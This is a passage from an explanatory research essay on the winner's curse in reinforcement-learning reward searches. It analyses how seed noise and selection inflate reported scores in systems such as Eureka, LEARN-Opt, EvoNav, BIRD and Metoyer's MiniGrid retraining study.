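An average over ten runs still contains luck, and luck that differs between two contexts makes their rankings look less alike than they are. For ordinary correlations, with independent noise in the two contexts,

measured correlation = true correlation × √(q₁q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the real shares of the ten-run averages in the two contexts. If the scores follow bell curves, a τ of 0.12 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.19, and a τ of 0.04 to about 0.06. Suppose the seed noise were three times the spread of true values, as in the robot-arm example of the previous section. The real share would be 53%, and the true correlations would lie between about 0.12 and 0.36. To turn a true correlation of 0.9 into 0.19, the seed noise would have to be about six times the spread. That is possible for a batch of similar rewards but less likely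 for thousands of very different ones. The direct test would be to train every reward on ten more seeds in the same context and correlate the two sets of averages, because no correlation between contexts should be expected to exceed that figure by much.

Booth and colleagues ran larger experiments on selected rewards, and the results are harder to explain by luck. They took the reward with the values −1, −1, −1 and 0.1, which had given very different results at two discount factors, and trained 1,000 more agents at each. The average score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. They also took the best reward for one context and compared it in that context with the top three from another, again with 1,000 runs each. It did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. If the true order were the same in every context and the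 ten-run rankings differed only because of noise, it would have won little more than half of them. The 18 comparisons are not independent, because some share rewards, but the result is still far from an even split.

The rerun with neural networks shows that a reward's performance does depend on the learning algorithm, but that luck also had a large effect on the original results. In the original ten runs, one expert-written reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs the difference was still significant, but the intervals for the two averages were centred on about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap had shrunk by almost half. A gap usually shrinks when researchers pick the most extreme difference among 107 rewards and measure it again. The change also shows how far off ten-run averages can be in this experiment, so noise may have considerably lowered the correlations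 between neural-network algorithms.

The correlations also give equal weight to every part of the ranking. If many of the 5,196 rewards fail in both contexts, their order is mostly noise, which pulls τ towards zero even if the two contexts agree on which rewards are good. The experiments still show that the best reward can depend on the context, but the correlations of 0.04 to 0.12 probably understate how well results in one context predict results in another.

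### Thirty experts design a reward

To find out whether this happens when people design rewards by hand, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to solve the same gridworld. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination, with a bonus of $10 for the top ten. On average they tried 4.1 different rewards.

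The researchers then replaced the participants' own algorithms with DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings, and trained ten agents per algorithm with every reward that a participant had tried. They counted a participant as having overfit if a reward the participant had tried and rejected beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, with at least one of these algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that described the task correctly in its easier layouts, 15 had overfit. One of them had tried a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted one that averaged 1,031.

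Luck could have affected this count in two ways. First, the experts had usually seen only a few runs, so some may have submitted a reward because of a good run rather than because it suited their algorithm. Second, the threshold is only four steps per 200-step episode, and the ten-run averages could be off by much more than that. With about three rejected rewards and three algorithms, each participant had around nine chances to cross it. The 68% is therefore better read as the share of experts who passed over a reward that looked better elsewhere, whatever the reason, than as a clean measure of overfitting.

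### Why fresh seeds do not reveal dependence on context

The score of a reward in a given run can be divided into its general merit across contexts, its fit to this particular context, and luck:

score = general merit + fit to the context + luck

Retraining on fresh seeds averages out luck, but not a reward's fit to its training context, because the algorithm, settings and environment are the same in every run. Selection favours rewards with a good fit just as it favours lucky ones. Suppose that general merit and fit each have a standard deviation of 0.05 among sixteen candidates. Even with unlimited seeds, the winner's score would exceed its average across contexts by about 0.06. Re-evaluating it in the same context would give the same score. Only training in other contexts exposes this kind of error, and some researchers report such tests across algorithms alongside their main results.

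Whether a feature of the environment counts as luck or context depends on whether the designer redraws it for each run. An easy layout is luck if every run places the food and water in new corners, but if all runs share one layout, a reward can be fitted to it. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* reports experiments that crossed three independently collected batches of training data with eight seeds. The variation came mainly from the batch and from differences between runs that neither batch nor seed explained. A designer who changes the seed but reuses the batch would therefore miss part of the variation.

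A reward's results can also depend on the model's state when training starts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of the same language model on identical responses with randomly assigned rewards. One version was saved at the end of general training, and the other after another five billion tokens of more selective text. Responses written by the earlier version could raise the later one's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier version itself reached at most 9.5%. The comparison had 16 paired repetitions, so a lucky seed is not a plausible explanation.

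Differences between rewards can also disappear when the learning algorithm changes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a modest algorithm for its robot-arm tasks because a stronger one solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward. A reward that far outperforms the others with the modest algorithm may have no advantage with the stronger one.

Some researchers take these problems as a reason not to judge rewards by training results alone. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat tuning a reward to improve an agent's performance as a warning sign. They recommend keeping one reward to measure the outcomes people want and tuning only a second one that helps the agent learn. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that needs no training, so seeds and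 algorithms cannot affect it. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the measure is how closely that ranking agrees with the order of the returns the reward gives them. But a reward that ranks behaviour perfectly can still be hard to learn from, as a reward given only for success often is, so the measure cannot replace training when the aim is a reward that agents can learn from easily.

### When only the best policy counts

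A designer who wants one good policy and can train several agents may have good reason to choose the erratic reward on purpose, because only the best run matters. Training m agents with the erratic reward from the example and keeping the best gives an expected score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.5ᵐ, which is 0.55 for one run, 0.78 for two and 0.97 for five. The steady reward gives 0.70 however many times the designer repeats it, so the erratic reward is the better choice for two or more runs.

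Research on "extreme bandits" studies this kind of choice. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, usually to find the one with the highest average. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) explains that a player who keeps only the single largest payout should instead look for the machine with the heaviest upper tail, meaning the one most likely to produce very large values. *Extreme bandits* (2026) defines the best machine as the one with the highest expected maximum over the available plays. For reward functions, the equivalent is the expected best score in m training runs, which replaces the true value.

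That number depends on m, and one high score does not show that it is large. Suppose the erratic rewards scored 1.00 in only 5% of their runs and 0.10 in the rest. A single-run search with eight of them would pick one 34% of the time and report a perfect score, but five more runs with that reward would give an expected best of only 0.30. The expected best would not exceed the steady 0.70 until 22 runs. To choose an erratic reward sensibly, the designer has to estimate how often it succeeds, which again takes repeated runs.

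The designer must also be able to identify the best policy by testing the policies under conditions close to those of eventual use. Everyone who later trains with the reward has to repeat the m runs.

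## How do published reward searches select and report their winners?

Most recent reward searches train only one policy on each candidate, so the winner's score is badly inflated. How much of that inflation remains in the published result depends on what the researchers do next. Some train new policies on the winning reward with new seeds and report those results. Others report the score of the policy that won the search, and several also pick the best checkpoint or the best of several searches.

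### From averaged lifetimes to single runs

The gridworld search of Singh and colleagues in 2009 largely avoided the winner's curse, because it tried every reward in a fixed set and averaged many simulated lifetimes for each. If each mean came from 200 lifetimes, as in their published curves, its noise was 0.07σ. With 3,240 equally good rewards, the highest mean would then have exceeded the true value by about 0.25σ on average, compared with 2.2σ for the highest result among 40 equally good rewards run once each.

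In Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes 16 rewards at a time, the system trains only one PPO policy on each in a fast simulator, and the language model bases the next 16 on the best reward. Three later systems build on this loop. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which needs no task metric from the designer. Language models write several measures of success, and the system picks the winner by a vote among these measures. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) searches for rewards that teach a robot to cross a crowd, and screens candidates with little compute before any full training. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles (exploring, refining and recombining) and keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far. The BIRD benchmark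 reimplements Eureka and other methods so that researchers can compare them under the same conditions.

| Search | Runs per candidate | Candidates per search | Best checkpoint used | Winner retrained | Searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka (Ma and colleagues) | 1 | 80 | Yes, best of 10 in each final run | Yes, 5 new runs | 5 |
| LEARN-Opt (Cardenoso and Caarls) | 1, always on the same seed | 40 | No | Yes, on the search seed and 4 new ones | 10 |
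| EvoNav (Zhao and colleagues) | 1 per round | 8, revised over 3 rounds of full training | – | – | – |
| R2E (Chang and colleagues) | – | 80 | – | Yes, on 5 seeds | – |
| BIRD (*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*) | 1 | 40 for most methods | For some methods, best of up to 20 | Probably not | 10 or 5 |

A dash marks a detail that the paper's main text does not give. These missing details matter most for EvoNav, whose lead is small. With the crowd's behaviour randomized, its robot reached the goal in 93.2% of episodes, compared with 91.4% for the best rival method. If each figure came from one policy tested over 500 episodes, the number EvoNav used in its last search stage, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points from evaluation luck alone. The paper reports these figures with a ±0.6 or ±0.7 that it does not explain. Elsewhere it gives 91.2% for EvoNav with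 the same language model, and 84.3% instead of 89.4% for the hand-designed baseline. The test conditions may have differed, but these unexplained discrepancies are at least as large as EvoNav's 1.8-point lead.

EvoNav's published pseudocode also leaves it unclear which reward the last score belongs to. The language model revises every candidate once more after its final training run, then ranks the candidates by measurements from before that revision. If the pseudocode is accurate, the search returns rewards it has never used to train a policy.

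### What Eureka's retraining removes

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of up to 400 training runs. They then trained five new policies with each final reward. In each new run, they tested ten checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at fixed intervals) and recorded the highest value of the task metric. The published score is the average of these five maxima.

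The retraining removes the training and evaluation luck that helped a reward win its search, but taking the best of ten checkpoints adds some luck back. Suppose training has levelled off and the checkpoint scores vary independently around 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of ten will then average about 68%. Averaging over five runs makes this figure steadier but doesn't lower it, because each run contributes its own maximum. The real effect is probably smaller, since neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and early ones are often much worse than late ones.

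Some of this gain is real. A designer can save ten checkpoints, test them and keep the best, and the reward's true value can be defined for that whole procedure. Only the part of the gain that comes from luck in the ten tests is spurious. That part is probably small in Eureka, which averages the task metric over many simulated copies of the environment. But a designer who uses the final policy should expect less than the published score.

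The comparison rewards went through the same final procedure. The human-written rewards that came with the tasks, and the plain task metric used as a reward, each got five runs, with the best of ten checkpoints taken from each run. All methods used the same PPO settings, which gave the human-written rewards an advantage because the settings had been tuned for them.

Applying the same rule to every reward can still favor some over others, because the maximum score rises with the size of the fluctuations during training. Ma and colleagues note that on the 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, the training curves of Eureka's rewards were on average less smooth than those of the human rewards. If checkpoint scores varied by 6 points with one reward and by 3 with another, taking the best of ten checkpoints would give the first reward an advantage of up to 5 points.

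*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested a different rule, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate's own reward. This was one of only four design choices, out of 30, that clearly improved results. Because the rule does not use the task metric, lucky test results on that metric cannot directly decide which checkpoint it keeps. Keeping the highest task metric seen during training showed no clear benefit.

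### The best of five searches

Ma and colleagues run five searches per task, which give five final rewards, but their main results show only one. They mention that all their experiments use the maximum, except one that averages over the five searches. They may have picked the reward with the highest search score and then retrained it, in which case the selection doesn't bias the new runs' scores. Or they may have retrained all five and reported the highest average, which would be a second selection by noisy scores. In that case, with the noise and spread of the robot-arm example (σ = 0.15, s = 0.05), the best of five averages, each over five runs, would overstate its reward's value by about 6 points.

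The difference affects the paper's best-known result, that Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on 24 of 29 tasks (83%). Suppose all the rewards were equally good and equally noisy. If the researchers selected one Eureka reward before retraining, Eureka would win about half the tasks, and it would win 24 or more in about one in 3,700 such studies. If they retrained all five and kept the best, the human reward would have to outscore all five to win, which happens one time in six, so Eureka would win 83% of the tasks by luck alone.

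The size of the improvements is therefore better evidence than the number of wins. The average improvement over the human rewards was 52%, even after the researchers capped the scores on the most extreme tasks, and the kind of luck just described would not easily produce an improvement that large. Their confidence intervals for the two-handed tasks combine 100 runs, five for the final reward on each of 20 tasks. These intervals account for random variation in the new runs, but not in the choice of reward.

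The human rewards had also been through selection, since their designers had already tuned them. L2R, the automated method used for comparison, fills in reward templates. It was given five searches of 16 candidates each, a fifth of Eureka's number. The paper also includes a fairer comparison after Eureka's first round, when both methods had tried equally many rewards, and L2R was already behind.

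When Chang and colleagues reran Eureka with a different language model, its rewards beat the human rewards on four of six tasks. The original paper reported that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all six. The change of language model could explain the difference as easily as selection could.

Cardenoso and Caarls publish both the average and the best of their ten searches. Averaged over ten searches, the final rewards of LEARN-Opt and Eureka were worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks, but LEARN-Opt's best reward out of ten beat the default on three of them. The researchers conclude that a designer has to run the search several times and keep the best result.

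That advice is sensible, but the score of the best reward is again too high, because the researchers chose it by its average over the four new seeds and reported the same average. If the ten rewards were equally good, the highest of their averages would exceed their true value by 0.77σ, or about 12 points when σ is 0.15. An unbiased estimate would need a further set of seeds, because the researchers used these four to choose among searches.

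The researchers also report the score on the search seed as "peak performance", for designers who want a policy rather than a reward. Rerunning a winner on that seed keeps most of its training luck, to the extent that the simulator gives the same results each time. All five rounds also used the same search seed, so the language model may have adapted its revisions to it.

### Does BIRD report policies or rewards?

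The main comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers six published methods and two new ones. Every method uses the same learning algorithm on a given benchmark, and almost every search trains 40 policies, one for each candidate reward function, with eight candidates in each of five rounds. The researchers ran ten searches per method on each of 15 tasks with simulated arms and simple walking robots, and five per method on each of six harder tasks with assistive robots and humanoids.

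The paper gives conflicting evidence about whether the scores come from the policies that won or from newly trained ones. One table caption mentions a "final retrain" of the reward that each search returns. But according to the description of compute use, each search trains 40 policies, one for each candidate. The detailed results plot the score of "the policy each search would return" after each round, and retraining the current winner every round would have taken five more policies per search. The curves therefore almost certainly show the scores of the winning policies. The summary scores probably come from those policies too, unless the researchers ran a final retraining that the stated count leaves out.

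If so, the scores are fair estimates of how good a policy each method delivers, apart from evaluation luck, but they overestimate how well the reward would do in a new training run. Running ten searches per task shows how much results vary between searches, but averaging the ten scores does not remove this bias, because selection biases each of them upward.

The comparison between methods is less affected, because most of them choose among 40 policies and benefit from luck to a similar degree. The main exception is CARD, which writes one reward per round, trains four policies in all, and returns its last reward without ranking them. If every reward were equally good and σ were 0.15, a method that kept the best of 40 runs would score 32 points higher than CARD without having found a better reward. CARD did score lower in the benchmark, though by less than the researchers expected from its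 roughly tenfold smaller training budget. Some of the gap may be luck, because the other methods had more runs to choose from.

The methods also differ in the score they use for selection. On the robot-arm tasks, most rank candidates by the same success rate that the paper reports, so a lucky test both gets a candidate selected and raises the published score. RDA and one of the new methods instead show video frames to a vision-language model and rank candidates by its rating. A mistaken rating can make them keep a worse policy, but it does not raise that policy's measured success rate. Such mistakes were common among high-scoring policies, where the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both methods still benefit from training luck, because a policy that learned unusually well also looks better on video.

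### Curves that can only rise

Papers on reward search usually graph the best score so far against the number of rounds or training runs. Ma and colleagues plot the performance of the best reward after each round, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* plots the best score among the first C candidates. If the graph uses search scores, the curve cannot fall, and each new highest score raises it, whether the improvement came from the reward or from luck.

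Suppose a language model proposes 40 rewards in five rounds, and all of them have a true value of 0.50 and a seed noise of 0.15. With one run each, the average curve would look like this:

| Rounds completed | Policies trained | Best score so far | True value of the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

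The curve climbs by 11 points after the first round, quickly at first and then more slowly, which looks like progress with diminishing returns. The BIRD researchers observed diminishing returns from additional rounds and suggest that later revisions mostly adjust the weights of existing reward terms. That explanation is plausible, but a search that made no progress would produce a curve of the same shape.

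In BIRD's budget experiment, each candidate's score is the best success rate over the checkpoints of its run. After 80 candidates, a curve therefore shows the highest of many hundreds of test results. Averaging the curves from several searches smooths them, but they still rise through luck.

Comparing searches with equal numbers of candidates gives better evidence. If the rewards differed only by luck, the best of 16 would score the same on average whether the language model wrote all 16 at once or revised one reward 15 times. BIRD made this comparison with Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks. The arrangement made no visible difference on seven of them. On the other three, including drawer opening and peg insertion, a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback from earlier rounds apparently helped. Ma and colleagues likewise found that two rounds of 16 outperformed one round of 32 on both of their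 sets of tasks.

Retraining the selected reward provides another check, because if more rounds of search only produced luckier winners, the retrained scores would not rise. Chang and colleagues varied the number of rounds while keeping 16 candidates per round, and their method retrains the final reward on five seeds. When two robot hands had to uncap a pen, the success rate was 39% after one round, 65% after three, 90% after five and 92% after seven. Results on the two other tasks also improved at every step. Each figure comes from so few searches that the exact size of the gains is uncertain, but the consistent rise is hard to explain unless the later rewards really were better.

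### What repeated rounds do to luck

In a single round, luck affects which reward wins and what score it gets. Over several rounds, it also affects which rewards the search can accept later and which ones the language model writes next.

The winner in the robot-arm example has a search score of 0.78 but a true value of 0.53. As the incumbent, it sets the score that new candidates have to beat. A candidate with a true value of 0.63 is much better, but it has only a 16% chance of scoring above 0.78 in a single run. If all eight candidates in the next round were that good, the search would keep the worse incumbent a quarter of the time. When one of the eight does win, its score averages at least 0.86, and later candidates have to beat that score.

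Small improvements are even harder to recognize. If the eight candidates have a true value of 0.56, at least one beats the incumbent 45% of the time, compared with 32% if they are no better than the incumbent. Replacing the incumbent is therefore weak evidence that the new rewards are better. The problem gets worse if later rounds only adjust weights, as the BIRD researchers suggest, because the true values lie closer together while the seed noise stays the same.

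Requiring a new reward to win by a clear margin would not solve this. If it had to beat 0.78 by 0.10, the successor with a true value of 0.63 would succeed in 5% of runs, compared with 16% without the margin. A strict rule rejects some new rewards with lucky scores, but it also makes an incumbent with a lucky score harder to replace.

The systems differ in how long a reward function that scored well by luck influences the search. Eureka stores the highest-scoring reward function of the whole search, with its original score, as its eventual output. But it bases each new round only on the previous round's winner, even if an earlier reward function scored higher. Eureka therefore uses a lucky winner to guide one round of revisions and then stops showing it to the language model, although it may still return it as the final result.

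Chang and colleagues regard this forgetting as a flaw because one bad round can make the search lose a good design, so they keep a pool of five rewards. The pool also keeps lucky rewards, each of which stays until enough others have outscored it. Chang and colleagues describe the score needed to enter the pool as a steadily rising standard of quality, but if each candidate gets one run, that score would rise even if the rewards were not improving. With 80 equally good rewards and the noise of the earlier example, the fifth-best score would climb from about 0.59 after the first round to about 0.74 after the last. In their experiments, a pool of five did better than pools of 3, 8, 12 or 16, which suggests that remembering several good rewards is useful but does not show how many of the five were lucky.

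Luck in training also affects the feedback the language model receives. After each round, Eureka shows the model how the task metric and each component of the winning reward changed during that reward's single training run. According to the prompt, the model "must rewrite the entire reward function" if success stayed near zero, and should rescale, rewrite or discard any component that hardly changed, on the grounds that the agent could not optimize it. These rules are reasonable for a typical run, but in an unlucky one the agent may never get far enough for a useful component to change, and the model will then remove something that would have worked on another seed. In a lucky run, a component that usually causes trouble may look harmless.

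The records evidently help, even though they are noisy. When Ma and colleagues gave the language model only the task metric, the average normalized score on their nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%. For this experiment they averaged over the five searches instead of taking the best, so the result does not depend on one lucky search.

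## What happens when winning rewards are retrained on fresh seeds?

If luck contributed to a winning reward's search score, the score should fall when someone trains with that reward again on new seeds. Few researchers publish both scores. In the most direct test so far, Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, retrained the six best rewards from two searches. Three of the scores fell, as expected, but the other three rose.

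### Two searches and six finalists

The tasks are small grid puzzles from the MiniGrid collection. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In UnlockPickup, it has to unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. An agent rewarded only for solving UnlockPickup learns almost nothing.

Each candidate in Metoyer's searches adds a second reward, modelled on bodily needs, to the task's own. The agent has four needs, with levels h between 0 and 1, and four kinds of event relieve them: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door (or opening a box). The agent's overall drive is

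V = sum over the four needs of w × h²

where w is the weight of each need, and the extra reward on each step is the amount by which V falls. Every need has a weight, an amount of relief per event and a rate at which it grows back, so twelve numbers define a candidate.

One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, shifts the distribution towards the best of them, and draws again. The other drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 rewards, with three seeds on each of the two tasks. A run's score was its success rate averaged over all of training, so quick learning counted as well as final success. The search score was the average over the two tasks.

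Metoyer then retrained the top three rewards from each search on ten fresh seeds per task. The number of finalists and the rule for choosing between them were public before the first search run, so the results could not influence either.

| Search | Candidate | Search score | Re-evaluated score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
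| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random | 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

Every CMA-ES finalist had a higher search score than every random-search finalist, but the order of the two groups reversed completely when the finalists were retrained on fresh seeds. A designer who trusted the search scores would have concluded that CMA-ES had found a reward 0.10 better than any from random search. The retraining that corrected this error took 120 of the 1,560 training runs.

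### Explaining the falls and the rises

The winner's curse explains the falls in score quite well. In Metoyer's final experiment, the scores from 20 runs with candidate 113 had a standard deviation of 0.058 on DoorKey and 0.187 on UnlockPickup. With that much noise, a search score based on three runs per task has a standard error of about 0.057. If about fifty of the CMA-ES candidates were roughly equally good, the top three's search scores would be too high by about 0.11 on average, which is close to the actual average fall of 0.13.

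Fifty near-equals is a plausible number, because CMA-ES is designed to draw its later candidates close to its earlier winners. Random search does not do this, and most of its candidates were poor. Their average search score, calculated from Metoyer's tables, was about 0.14, compared with 0.38 for CMA-ES. With fewer good candidates competing for the top places, luck had less influence on which ones got there. The winner's curse therefore predicts a smaller fall for the random-search finalists, and it does not explain why all three rose.

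Some of the rise may be chance. A selected reward is expected to score lower on retraining, but any single re-evaluation can still come out high. Judging by the final runs of candidate 57, noise alone gives the difference between a search score and a re-evaluated score a standard deviation of about 0.047. Rises of 0.022 and 0.042 are within one standard deviation. A rise of 0.108 is more than two, and is harder to attribute to chance in a reward that had already been selected.

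Metoyer suggests differences between the seed panels as a competing explanation. The CMA-ES finalists and the random-search finalists trained on different panels of ten fresh seeds, so one group may have had harder puzzles or worse starting weights. But averaging over ten seeds limits this effect. Even if all the seed noise were the same for every reward on a panel, a typical panel would shift its group by only 0.02 or 0.03.

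The search panels had only three seeds per task, so they could have shifted scores more. In CMA-ES, all candidates in a generation shared a panel, and each generation got a new one. Candidates 92 and 94 appear, from their numbers, to belong to the same generation, so an easy panel could have lifted both above better rewards from other generations. The random-search finalists appear to come from three different batches, so a single hard panel cannot explain all three rises.

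The runs also used whatever processors the cloud provider assigned, and the same seed gave different results on different processor types. Metoyer mentions this as an additional source of noise. It would lower one group's results and raise the other's only if some processors led to better learning and the groups had unequal shares of them.

Metoyer tested none of these explanations and labels the winner's-curse reading exploratory. Retraining all six finalists on one common panel would have tested the idea about panels with fairly little compute, but the study did this only for the two winners.

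### Choosing again on the new scores

Metoyer also used the re-evaluated scores to pick candidate 113 from the CMA-ES finalists and candidate 57 from the random-search finalists. Both rewards then went through a final evaluation on the same 20 additional seeds per task. The final averages below are based on Metoyer's separate results for the two tasks.

| Stage | Runs per task | Candidate 113 (CMA-ES) | Candidate 57 (random) |
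|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3 | 0.692 | 0.610 |
| Re-evaluation, used to choose one of three | 10 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| Final evaluation | 20 | 0.593 | 0.581 |

Candidate 113's score stayed almost exactly at its re-evaluated value. Candidate 57's score fell by 0.051, almost entirely because its score on UnlockPickup fell from 0.389 to 0.294.

A re-evaluated score is unbiased only until someone uses it to choose a reward. The gaps between the three random-search finalists' scores (0.632, 0.626 and 0.619) were smaller than each score's standard error of about 0.02, so candidate 57 won that round largely by luck. If three rewards are equally good, the best of their ten-seed averages can be expected to overstate its true value by about 0.02 with candidate 57's level of noise and 0.03 with candidate 113's. The two actual falls, 0.051 and 0.003, average 0.027, which is in line with the theory, though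 two cases can't confirm it.

The second selection bias was much smaller than the first, because the choice was among three rewards instead of 120 and each score averaged more runs. It was still large enough to matter here. Candidate 113 led by 0.08 in the search, trailed by 0.04 on re-evaluation, and led by 0.01 at the end. The final lead has a standard error of about 0.03, so the results don't show which reward is better on the tasks used to select them. Metoyer had predicted that the CMA-ES winner would do better on both tasks, but neither test supported this.

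If the study had stopped after the re-evaluation, it would have reported a score about 0.05 too high for candidate 57 and a small advantage for random search that did not last. Metoyer avoided this by treating the re-evaluated scores as selection scores and basing the main comparisons on the final runs.

### Failures that more seeds would not have shown

The final evaluation also included KeyCorridor, a puzzle neither search had used, in which the agent must fetch a key from a side room to open a locked door. Candidate 113 scored 0.457 on it and candidate 57 only 0.298, a clear difference between two rewards that had looked equally good. Even with candidate 113, the agent solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs, whereas it succeeded in all 20 with a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand. That reward also encouraged exploration, but in this puzzle it counted no pickup except the key and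 no door except the locked one.

In another test, Metoyer gave the agent an action that reset all its needs to zero, which rewarded it for the whole remaining drive at once. With candidate 113, the average score on DoorKey fell from 0.829 without the action to 0.136 with it. Agents trained with the plain task reward, on other seeds, scored 0.286. Running more seeds on the original tasks would not have revealed this weakness, because it appears only when the environment changes.

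### Other reward searches with both scores

A second pair of scores comes from *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026), a search for rewards that would teach a small language model to solve school arithmetic problems. A larger model wrote 50 rewards over five rounds. The researchers trained the small model once with each, then combined the best rewards into seven ensembles and trained it once with each of those. They ranked the rewards and ensembles by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls with both wrong and missing answers.

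The best ensemble scored 0.795, then 0.789 and 0.771 when retrained on two new seeds. The published average of 0.785 includes the run that won the selection, so the fair figure is 0.780, the average of the two new runs. The drop of 0.015 is small because the noise is small, with a standard deviation of 0.013 across the three runs. Five of the seven ensembles were statistically indistinguishable, and with this much noise, the best of five equally good ensembles would be expected to overstate its value by 0.015. The observed drop matches that estimate, but with only two new runs, such a close match is partly coincidence.

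This small fall was still larger than the winner's lead over the runner-up, which had scored 0.789, so Ahmadi and colleagues describe the ranking of the top ensembles as exploratory. Their broader result, that the discovered rewards help, is much safer, because the model scored only 0.609 when trained without any of them. But retraining could not remove luck that came from the test questions, because the researchers used the same 1,319 questions to rank the rewards, choose the ensemble and score the new runs. If the winner happened to suit those questions, it would have kept that advantage on every seed.

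Other researchers have retrained their winning rewards but don't report the search and retrained scores side by side. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) presents ARBO, in which a language-model agent can look up the full record of every earlier candidate before it writes new ones. The researchers compared ARBO with five other methods, including Eureka, and gave each method up to 128 candidates per task. All the searches trained on seed 0. On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, the best rewards had average search success rates of 0.918 for ARBO and 0.792 for Eureka. The researchers retrained the winners on seeds 1 to 5 but show those results only as learning curves in an appendix.

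Methods can benefit unequally from luck even when they produce the same number of candidates. If a method produces many good candidates, as CMA-ES did in Metoyer's study, more of them are close enough in quality for luck to decide which scores highest. ARBO's candidates were better on average than those of the other methods, so its winners' scores may also be more inflated, although success rates close to 1.00 limit the inflation on some tasks. The higher average is still good evidence for ARBO because it includes all candidates, not just the luckiest, though it could reflect adaptation to seed 0.

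Cardenoso and Caarls come closer to a direct comparison because they report results for the search seed and the four new seeds separately. For the quadcopter and a robot arm called Franka, they note that scores on the new seeds could be low even though the search seed had produced much better policies. The winner's curse predicts such a drop. However, their bar chart shows the best candidates under each criterion, and the best candidate on the search seed may not be the best on the new seeds, so the bars may represent different candidates.

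Chang and colleagues also retrain their final reward. They plot the progress of the search on 14 tasks as the best performance so far, averaged over five seeds. Such a curve cannot show whether a winning reward did worse when they trained with it again.

There is very little numerical evidence. The two studies that report both original and retrained scores cover seven rewards: six sets of drives for grid puzzles and one ensemble for arithmetic. Four of the seven scored lower after retraining. None of them is for robot control, although most language-model reward searches produce rewards for that purpose.

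### Older evidence from algorithm settings

Researchers have studied this bias for longer in the tuning of algorithm settings. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tuned algorithms on 1, 3, 5 or 10 seeds, then tested the best configuration on seeds not used in tuning. (The text gives the number of test seeds as five, but a table caption gives it as ten.) They used the standard problems of swinging up a two-jointed arm (Acrobot) and balancing a pendulum.

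They compared random search with two other tuning methods, DEHB and PB2. DEHB is an evolutionary method that tries many settings in short runs and continues the promising ones. PB2 trains several agents side by side and adjusts their settings during training. Each cell below gives the average cost over repeated tunings, first on the tuning seeds and then on the test seeds. Lower is better.

| Problem | Tuning seeds | Random search | DEHB | PB2 |
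|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 78 → 137 | 71 → 341 | 305 → 354 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 88 → 99 | 76 → 381 | 301 → 411 |
| Acrobot | 5 | 89 → 117 | 79 → 465 | 229 → 472 |
| Acrobot | 10 | 108 → 100 | 156 → 465 | 405 → 474 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 89 → 168 | 112 → 151 | 78 → 841 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 151 → 159 | 125 → 145 | 133 → 171 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 135 → 398 | 127 → 350 | 134 → 661 |
| Pendulum | 10 | 145 → 150 | 742 → 319 | 282 → 469 |

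The configurations did worse on the test seeds than on the tuning seeds in 22 of the 24 cases. Going from one tuning seed to three improved the test result in four of the six comparisons. Going from three to five made it worse in all six, and using ten recovered only part of the loss. Eimer and colleagues conclude that more tuning seeds help only up to a point, because evaluating every configuration on many seeds makes tuning harder.

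They point to the scores on the tuning seeds, which were worse with ten seeds than with one in every comparison. But these scores would get somewhat worse even if tuning were no harder and the chosen configuration were just as good, because using more seeds makes the winner's score less inflated. Random search on Acrobot fits this explanation. Its tuning score, where lower is better, rose from 78 to 108, while its test score fell from 137 to 100.

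The bad results at five seeds may also be largely due to a few failures. On the pendulum, the test costs of random search at five seeds had a standard deviation of 486 across repeated tunings, more than their average of 398. One or two disastrous configurations can produce such figures, so they are weak evidence on whether five seeds are generally worse than three.

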